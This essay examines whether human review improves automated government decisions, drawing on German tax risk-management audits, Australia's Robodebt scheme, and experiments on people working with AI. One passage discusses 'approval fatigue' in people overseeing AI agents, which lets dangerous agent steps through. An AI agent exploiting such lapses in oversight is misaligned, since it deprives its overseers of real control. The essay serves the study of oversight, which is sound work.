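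The rule for benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, is looser. It allows a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not mention discretion. An authority that automates must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. Baden-Württemberg proposed the same duty for its own administration in a bill printed by the state parliament, the Landtag.

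The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover procedures under the Fiscal Code, so automated tax assessments needed a separate legal provision. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, as reprinted by the legal publisher Haufe, lets tax offices make and correct assessments entirely by automated means unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. They may use the information they already hold and what the taxpayer has declared.

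The government had justified these changes by warning in its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, that without new rules the tax administration might soon be unable to do its job as the constitution requires. In its comments on the bill, Germany's Federal Court of Audit, the Bundesrechnungshof, explained that officials would handle only the risky cases and machines would assess the rest. Tax offices would also be able to weigh cost and expediency when deciding how far to investigate, and to consider groups of cases instead of single ones. Parliament was thus relaxing the duty to investigate each return while also removing the official. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets out what it required in exchange.

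### One tax return and four safeguards

Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use a *risk management system*, a program that sorts returns by whether they need a closer look, and sets four minimum requirements for it. Officials must fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, check whatever the program flags, and be able to select cases themselves. The authorities must also regularly review whether the system serves its purpose.

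Suppose a nurse in Kaiserslautern files her tax return electronically. She earned 42,000 euros, drove 18 kilometres to a clinic on 210 days and gave 150 euros to charity. Her employer has already sent her wage data to the tax office. She attaches no receipts, because taxpayers now mostly have to keep them and produce them only if the office asks.

The program compares her entries with rules about where the state tends to lose tax. For example, it flags an item declared for the first time or a figure far from the previous year's (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). If it flags nothing in her return, it calculates the tax and issues the assessment.

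Suppose she types 81 kilometres instead of 18. The program flags the distance, and an official has to find out whether she has moved house or mistyped. The official normally checks only the flagged item, not the donation.

Her return may also be selected at random for an official to examine. Rhineland-Palatinate, where she lives, cut the share of cases it selects this way from 3 percent to 2 percent, the rate in the other states, starting with the 2018 tax year. At that rate, a taxpayer can expect a random examination about once in fifty years. The official must then review the whole return, whether or not the program has flagged anything in it. An official may also choose her return without a prompt from the program, perhaps because they doubt expenses that several of the clinic's employees have claimed. The nurse can also ask for human review herself by filling in a field on the form for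 information she believes an official should consider.

Finally, working groups of federal and state officials use the results to adjust the system. If the random cases repeatedly include inflated distances that no rule had flagged, the groups can write a new rule.

Having officials check flagged cases and letting them select other cases themselves are partial decider requirements, because a person then examines some of the returns. Random selection and regular review concern quality, but they fall short of a full output requirement because the statute obliges the authorities to measure how well the system works without setting a maximum error rate. The authorities also keep the details of the risk rules secret where publication could help people evade tax, so a taxpayer cannot examine the filter. If the nurse thinks her assessment is wrong, she has a month to object, and the office must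 then reconsider the whole case.

The share of returns that never reach an official is growing, though it differs greatly between states and kinds of taxpayer. In Baden-Württemberg it rose from 12.61 percent of income tax cases in 2022 to 15.93 percent in 2024 (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg, *Leistungsbilanz 2024*, 2025), and to 18 percent in 2025. The Thüringer Finanzministerium gives a 2025 share of about 38 percent for employees, but only 12 percent for the group that includes landlords, farmers and the self-employed. This is probably because employers report most of what a tax office needs to know about their employees, and nobody does this for farmers.

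### When officials skim the random sample

The German states run the tax offices, and their audit courts have checked individual files to see whether the safeguards work. In Rhineland-Palatinate the auditors re-examined 488 assessments from the random sample and found faults in 293, or 60 percent. Officials had inquired into the facts in only one case in five. Where an entry looked doubtful, they had skipped even simple checks, such as the distance between home and workplace. The auditors saw no difference in thoroughness between these cases and ordinary ones in which an official had only a few flags to work through.

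To reach the 60 percent, the auditors counted mistakes of law that affected or might have affected the tax, and every failure to look into the facts properly. The figure is therefore not an error rate for the software, or even for the tax bills. The mistakes they could quantify had cost the state about 184,000 euros and taxpayers about 9,000. One would expect this imbalance from a procedure that mostly accepts what people declare.

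The effect on the regular review, which depends mainly on the random sample, is more troubling. If an official accepts a false distance of 81 kilometres, the statistics count the return as correct and the filter's decision not to flag it as right, so poor checking by officials makes the program look better. In almost 40 percent of the cases the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined, the taxpayer's details had also been entered incorrectly, so the filter compared the wrong numbers.

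The state tax authority replied that most of these cases dated from before it had trained its staff, and that officials were now changing more of the sampled returns. The auditors wanted firmer measures, including instructions that a full examination requires a higher standard than "credible and plausible". They also wanted heads of section to countersign the random cases, which would be a new decider requirement meant to make the check on quality reliable.

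Bavaria's audit court, the ORH, had the same complaint. Its *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) records its exchanges with the state government. The finance ministry declined to set up quality teams for the random cases because no state had evidence that they help. The auditors replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia has such teams, so there could hardly be evidence from several states. By November 2024 the ministry had added the subject to a conference and several training courses, and the auditors considered their concerns largely met. However, the training does not show whether officials now examine the sample properly.

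The Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) concluded that the system basically works and helps the people who use it. It looked at rental income, which the program could check for up to seven properties per return. From the eighth property on, officials had to work without the program, and the auditors found markedly more errors there. Returns with more properties are also more complicated, which may explain part of the difference.

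A wrong rule can persist whether software or officials apply it. Bavarian tax offices have issued millions of assessments with an incorrect deduction for church tax, even though they held all the data for a correct calculation, according to the ORH's *Sonderausgabenabzug der Kirchensteuer* (2025). The mistakes went against taxpayers more often than in their favour, and the finance ministry had known of them since at least 2011. The auditors blamed the procedure, so an official who followed it would presumably have reached the same wrong figure. The error lasted for more than a decade despite an agreed standard and an accountable ministry.

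A shortage of officials would make it hard to have one review every return again. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über Maßnahmen zur Stärkung der Einnahmenbasis* (2025) describes a tax administration that loses considerable revenue because it lacks staff and adequate technical support. It also criticises further delays to KONSENS, the joint software project of the federal government and the states, which the Bavarian ministry was counting on for better tools to evaluate the risk system.

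### Artificial intelligence in the filter

None of this requires AI. Baden-Württemberg's finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, reportedly said in November 2025 that AI systems already processed 18 percent of income tax returns. When members of the state parliament asked which systems he meant, the ministry replied that the 18 percent were ordinary automated cases, and that its offices used AI only for tasks such as research and summarising or translating public information (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026).

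North Rhine-Westphalia went further in May 2025, when it began using an AI module in the risk management system of four pilot offices (PwC Deutschland, *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung*, 2025). Sections 35a and 155(4) refer to automation in general, and section 35a's exclusion of discretion has no exception for AI. That exclusion concerns the final decision. A filter that learns from past cases can have a large effect without making that decision, because it influences which returns officials see. If engineers train it on the random sample, its training data will also include cases where officials missed something.

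### How Robodebt turned a year's income into a debt

Australian benefits for people who are unemployed or studying depend on their earnings in each fortnight, which they report every two weeks. The tax office holds figures that may cover a whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared the two sets of figures, and where they did not match, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. If it did not receive acceptable pay records, it divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*. The scheme relied heavily on this method to pursue overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the summary in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) from APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

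A simplified example shows how averaging income produces errors. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$100 in that fortnight. A student has no work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and receives A$6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 altogether. She owes nothing, but averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and so assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each, including those in which she was out of work.

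| Each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment is A$5,850. Another recipient who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and hid it while on benefit, would owe the same amount. The tax office has the same annual figure for both, so no amount of computing power could distinguish them without their payslips.

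Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who wrote a report for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that steady pay is a poor assumption for benefit recipients, many of whom do not work standard full-time hours. The assumption fits students especially poorly, because the Australian tax year runs from July to June and the academic year does not.

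The student could have cleared herself by producing payslips, but these could be very hard to get for someone whose alleged debt was five years old and whose employer might have closed. The department did not have to prove that she had earned anything while on benefit.

From July 2015 to November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, the trade publication Mortgage Business reported. It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or roughly A$2,000 each. The scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the department kept treating averaging as a sufficient basis for a debt until November 2019, the month the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

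### Officials who noticed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, delivered its report on 7 July 2023. The report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement that day, titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Holmes had heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. She had so little direct evidence of how the scheme came about that she had to piece much of that history together from emails and internal briefs.

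The Commission's evidence only partly supports the view that officials would have prevented all this. Anyone who opened the student's file could have seen that she had reported no earnings for half the year and then left the benefit, which looks much more like a new job than like fraud. People inside the government did see the problem, but there is much less evidence that seeing it was enough to stop it.

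Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The scheme began the following year. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance at the Department of Human Services, grew worried that others were misleading the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that she wrote to Campbell directly about "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and recovered debts. Averaging continued for more than two and a half years after her email.

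The same account describes two attempts at outside assurance. The government's Digital Transformation Agency had little time to look at planned changes to what users would see, and it insisted that nobody present its involvement as an endorsement. A research group called Data61 studied the accuracy of the tax office's data, but the Commission considered its report of limited use because the group had accidentally received faulty data. Even a perfect study of the data's accuracy would have missed the main problem, because the student's debt would have been false even if the tax office had recorded the A$26,000 correctly.

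In the scheme's first year, staff worked through the mismatches by hand and applied averages themselves when recipients did not supply pay records. An official who had to follow the instruction to average produced the same false debt as the computer.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department did not apply them to everyone else. The scheme also continued after several inquiries by oversight agencies. The Commission harshly criticised two of these agencies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, in passages collected in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt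 Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

Human involvement would probably have helped by limiting the number of debts raised, because an official who has to ask an employer for payslips before raising a debt can get through only so many files. But that protection comes from the rule requiring evidence. A programmer could build the same rule into software, so that it calculated a debt only for fortnights with a record of that fortnight's pay.

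This evidence calls for some caution, because governments set up royal commissions when warnings have failed. When a junior official's objection stops a bad plan early, there is usually no inquiry, and nobody counts it as a success for human judgment.

### Would the German safeguards have stopped it?

Germany's exclusion of discretionary decisions from automation would not have stopped Robodebt, because dividing an annual income by 26 and applying a reduction to the result is arithmetic, as mechanical as a German tax office's calculations. Robodebt was unlawful because it used average income where the statute required the income in each fortnight. It therefore also lacked the tie to the statute that might compensate for a missing official under German constitutional law.

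Requiring specific legal permission might have done more. Australian social security law already had a general provision letting the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treating those decisions as the head's own. A minister who must ask parliament for permission to automate a kind of decision has to describe the method in public, and the lawyers' 2014 objection would have been harder to ignore. Parliament could still have agreed, and might have changed the law to allow averaging.

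The two systems differ most sharply in how they treat figures that do not match. In Germany a mismatch is a reason to send the return to an official, whereas under Robodebt it started a process that could end in a debt unless the recipient disproved it. If the Australian department had followed the German rule in section 88(5) that officials must check what the program flags, an official would have had to check every case, because people entered the scheme through a mismatch.

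Random examination would also have exposed the fault quickly if the examiners had obtained real payslips. A method that fails for most people with irregular work produces errors that even a hundred files would reveal, although the results of such a small sample need careful reading. But examiners may not look that closely, as Rhineland-Palatinate shows, and a department can learn of an error and carry on, as the tribunal's rulings show.

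Germany's tax offices may have avoided a scandal like Robodebt for reasons other than their safeguards. The German programs had an easier task. Income tax is based on annual income, so an annual figure was the right one to use, whereas it was nearly useless for a fortnightly benefit. A German assessment without flags also largely accepts what the taxpayer has declared. Its typical mistake is to let someone pay too little, which the taxpayer has no reason to report and the public is unlikely to notice. Robodebt's mistakes took money from people on low incomes, who complained loudly and with good cause. The absence of a scandal is therefore weak evidence that German assessments are accurate.

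### Repayment and the new Australian rules

In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Many people got their money back five or more years after the department had taken it. The claimants' lawyers later returned to court with evidence the royal commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

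The Commission made 57 recommendations, according to The Standard. Two of them were to set up a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making and to create a common legal framework for automation in government services. Under the framework, the people affected would have a clear route to review, and the government would publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. In November 2023 the government accepted nearly all of the recommendations, some only in principle, and a year later it began consulting on the framework.

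A narrower rule takes effect on 10 December 2026 as part of a reform of privacy law. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make with computer programs that use personal information, if those decisions could significantly affect people. The rule does not require an official to take the decision or set any standard for its accuracy, so it would not have stopped the department from running Robodebt if its privacy policy had disclosed such decisions.

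## Experiments on what a human reviewer adds

German tax officials skimmed many of the returns they were supposed to examine in full, and Australian staff who averaged incomes by hand produced the same false debts as the computer. Both groups may have lacked time, instructions or authority, so their record does not show what reviewers who had all three could achieve. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing decisions made by people, by machines and by the two together.

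### When review creates more errors than it removes

Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the correct ones. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − d) stands for the errors the reviewer missed, and (1 − e)f for those the reviewer introduced. Suppose reviewers in a welfare office correct 40 percent of the software's errors and overturn 3 percent of its correct outputs. The table applies these rates to 100,000 claims.

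| Software's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000 | 2,400 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 2,700 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 2,850 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 400 | 2,970 | 3.57% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row. As the software improves, they have fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct output. The two effects cancel out when e = f/(d + f), which here is about 7 percent. Below that error rate, the office would make fewer mistakes without its reviewers. To be useful with software that errs in 5 percent of cases, they would have to correct more than 57 percent of its errors or overturn fewer than about 2.1 percent of its correct outputs.

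In practice, *d* and *f* vary. Reviewers may pay less attention once errors become rare, and the errors that better software still makes may be harder to spot. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although paying one claimant too much usually does less harm than leaving another without an income. An office could allow for this by letting reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. Their mistakes would then cost the state money but could not take a benefit away from anyone.

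Automation bias lowers *d*. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer who accepts everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate stays the same, while the organization pays another salary and gets a person's signature on its decisions. People can also show *algorithm aversion*, rejecting advice from software that is more accurate than they are, which raises *f*.

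### People, machines and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence from before the spread of generative AI. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. To compare different tasks, it divides each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of individual results. The resulting effect size is called Hedges' *g*, and a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

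People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many requirements for a human decider prescribe.

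In two tasks from a single study, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. People trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. They must have overturned at least 5 percent of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

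The people in these experiments lowered the quality of decisions where software already does better, which is also where a government is most tempted to drop the human decider. A legislature that wants to keep human deciders for other reasons can instead conclude that it should probably give them the software.

Newer systems have not changed this pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30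 papers at each stage.

Results also varied widely around these averages from one experiment to another. They were better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, which suggests that asking a person to redo or approve the AI's whole decision may be a poor use of the person. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 data. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in further experiments, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways.

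### Recruiters and lenders with a biased assistant

Legislators also expect reviewers to stop discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

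In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Some had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

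Participants followed the fair and generic versions of the AI equally often. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

Participants often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the recommended one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more than participants without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can evidently reject much of a system's useful advice and still adopt its prejudice.

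A rule that required only accuracy would have led an employer to choose the hiring model that discriminated. That generic model predicted performance correctly in 91 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for the fair one, though both figures come from a small dataset without a separate final test.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the centre's summary, recommends such guidance, along with training, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving people data on their own performance and possible biases.

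Outside an experiment, it is hard to prove that a reviewer was biased. The supplier of a hiring system and the employer who uses it may understand fairness differently, leaving no agreed unbiased outcome to compare with the reviewer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias.

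### Judges who receive a risk score

In parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release someone after an arrest receive scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. Each jurisdiction converts the scores into a recommendation, such as releasing the person without payment or requiring cash bail.

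Researchers cannot simply count judges' mistakes, because when a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers got around this by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge would see an algorithmic risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of this experiment, presents it as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions.

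Random assignment lets the researchers tell whether the score reduced mistakes without knowing how many mistakes there were, because both groups contain about the same share of harmless defendants. Suppose that share, which nobody knows, is 70 in 100, and the judge releases 55 harmless defendants without the score and 58 with it. Unnecessary demands for bail then fall from 15 to 12. If the true share were 80, they would fall from 25 to 22, which is the same difference.

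*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared 943 cases in Dane County in which the judge did not see a risk score with 948 in which the judge did, and found the judge's rate of mistakes unchanged. Automatically following the score's recommendations would probably have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without the score, and the difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and new violence. The recommendations too often called for cash bail from people who would have behaved if released. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse than the judge.

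Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a large mid-Atlantic city. They asked what would have happened if each judge had kept their own release rate but released the defendants with the lowest risk scores. Keeping the rate fixed ensures that a lenient judge does not look incompetent merely for being lenient. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the outcomes under lenient judges to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

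On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges would have done better by choosing at random. The judges who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

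An average across judges can thus hide a few who add a great deal. The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because the judges were different and the researchers defined a good decision differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted both unnecessary demands for bail and harmful releases as mistakes, while Angelova and colleagues kept the number of releases fixed and looked only at misconduct.

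A newer trial in four Utah counties shows how much the results depend on that definition. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in which judges decided from written documents alone, again seeing the PSA in a random half of cases. The judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. In cases where it recommended release, they imposed cash bail about 80 percent of the time when they could not see the recommendation and about 72 percent of the time when they could.

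Whether that made their decisions better depends on how one weighs bail against crime. The researchers distinguish defendants who would stay out of trouble either way, those whom bail would deter, those who would reoffend regardless, and those whom bail would push into reoffending. Demanding bail from someone in the first group takes that person's money or liberty without preventing a crime. The more weight one gives to avoiding unnecessary bail, the more often decisions made with the score are better than those made without it. A legislature that replaced judges with an output requirement would have to set this weight in advance, whereas each judge now sets it privately.

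Judges may also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which only some bail cases came with an algorithmic recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if an official recommendation supported it. Training judges to be more sceptical of machines would not remove this incentive to follow the recommendation.

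### Physicians, language models and agents

Evidence from medicine on what human judgment adds is mixed. Research summarised by Angelova and colleagues found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient. Many physicians who departed from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, did no better than chance. But physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

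In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those with conventional references only. The model alone, using prompts the researchers had prepared, scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score matters less today than the finding that physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them. In the generative AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people gained more from the AI on average, but they still did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone.

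Reviewing an AI agent is a different task because the agent carries out many steps in a row, such as searching files, changing them and sending messages, and asks its user to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers often treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper also cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more by themselves, and so are least prepared when the machine fails. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and does not measure how many dangerous steps people let through.

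Requiring human approval can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors, if some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose an agent requests approval 1,000 times and five of the steps are dangerous. A user as skilled as the welfare reviewers stops two of the five and needlessly blocks about 30 harmless steps, which raises the number of errors from five to about 33. But blocking a harmless step may waste a minute, while a dangerous one may delete a company's records. Review does more good than harm here if a dangerous step is more than about 15 times as harmful as a needless interruption. If fatigue reduces the share of dangerous steps the user catches from 40 percent to 4 percent and the needless blocks continue, that threshold rises to about 150 times.

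### Green's case against oversight rules

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, and none of the policies defines "meaningful".

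Much of Green's evidence concerns attempts to make oversight work. In several studies, explaining an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. London police officers checking matches from live facial recognition judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were. Green also reports a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening child neglect reports overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

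Green also argues that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence serves no purpose. After Detroit police arrested a man on an obviously false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators for sloppy work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Oversight rules can turn such investigators into what Elish called moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for the failures of systems they had little control over.

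Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, the agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate they were. The agency would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. Developers would test lay people first and then the practitioners who will oversee the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models this proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

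Under Green's proposal, a transparent algorithm that has passed rigorous tests may decide mainly or entirely alone if the decision needs little discretion. Green thinks too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, people should make it on their own unless good evidence shows that the algorithm helps them. German administrative law also bars full automation of discretionary decisions, but it does not require anyone to show beforehand that the software works.

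One weakness is that the existing human process faces no such test. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have failed it, and Michigan's agency would have failed it even for the fraud findings in which a person took part. If an agency has to spend two years proving that a new system is good enough, claimants live with the old errors in the meantime. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm leaves many other reforms open, which is true, but an agency may not carry them out. A fairer rule might require the same evidence about the officials as about the software.

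### Training, testing and other purposes

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures reflect how agencies treat reviewers. A person with only a few seconds for each file, as some insurers' physicians are reported to have had, will correct few errors, however capable they are. Green accepts that better design helps. For instance, people do better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Agencies have also tried requiring written reasons and a supervisor's consent for each override, which should lower *f* but may discourage reviewers from correcting real errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI agents be trained to recognize signs of fatigue, rotate between tasks, pause deliberately at important steps, and practice the skills they need to take over.

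Green doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem. Governments adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making one's own. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Still, reviewers only have to correct more errors than they create, and the best tenth of the judges did so, although the algorithm outperformed the rest. An agency could look for such people and let only them override the software.

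It would need to test its reviewers to find them, which takes less work than it sounds. If a reviewer accepts an output, the result is the same as without review. So an examiner who wants to know whether review does more good than harm only has to recheck the overrides. In the welfare office whose software errs in 5 percent of cases, reviewers override 4,850 outputs and are right in 2,000 of them, or 41 percent. A random sample of about 250 overrides would probably be enough to show that most were mistaken. For this check, the office needs to record the software's output before the reviewer sees it, and the examiner needs a standard for judging overrides.

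Checking overrides does not reveal how many errors the reviewers missed. To estimate that number, the agency could mix files with known errors into the normal workload, much as airports show baggage screeners occasional fake images of weapons. Testing reviewers regularly in this way would add an output requirement to a bare decider requirement, because they would have to perform well to keep the job.

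Another reply is that human oversight was always meant to provide more than accuracy. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) defends it partly as a source of accountability and empathy. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or has to care for siblings at home, and who then extends deadlines or offers another kind of assessment. An experiment that treated the marking scheme as the correct answer would count the teacher's leniency as an error. Some people may also simply prefer a human decision, and testing that would require experiments on public acceptance rather than accuracy.

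This reply is sound, but a reviewer's presence alone does not achieve these purposes. Corrêa and colleagues themselves conclude that the EU's AI Act supports them only in part. The Act gives too little guidance on how organisations should arrange oversight, and none on how long it should last. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, so the software may draw reviewers' attention away from the circumstances they were supposed to notice. If the purpose is empathy, an agency should at least be able to show that its reviewers speak to claimants and sometimes change a decision because of what they hear.

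### From the laboratory to the office

Laboratory tasks differ from official work in ways that could make reviewers look either better or worse than they are. The AI in the bird and hotel tasks was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so participants often saw errors. A caseworker whose software errs once in a hundred files may not see a mistake all morning and will find it harder to stay alert. Most experiments are also too short to show whether people lose skills after months of approving a machine's work. Participants may take more care because they know researchers are watching, or less because little is at stake, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where they earned about five euros.

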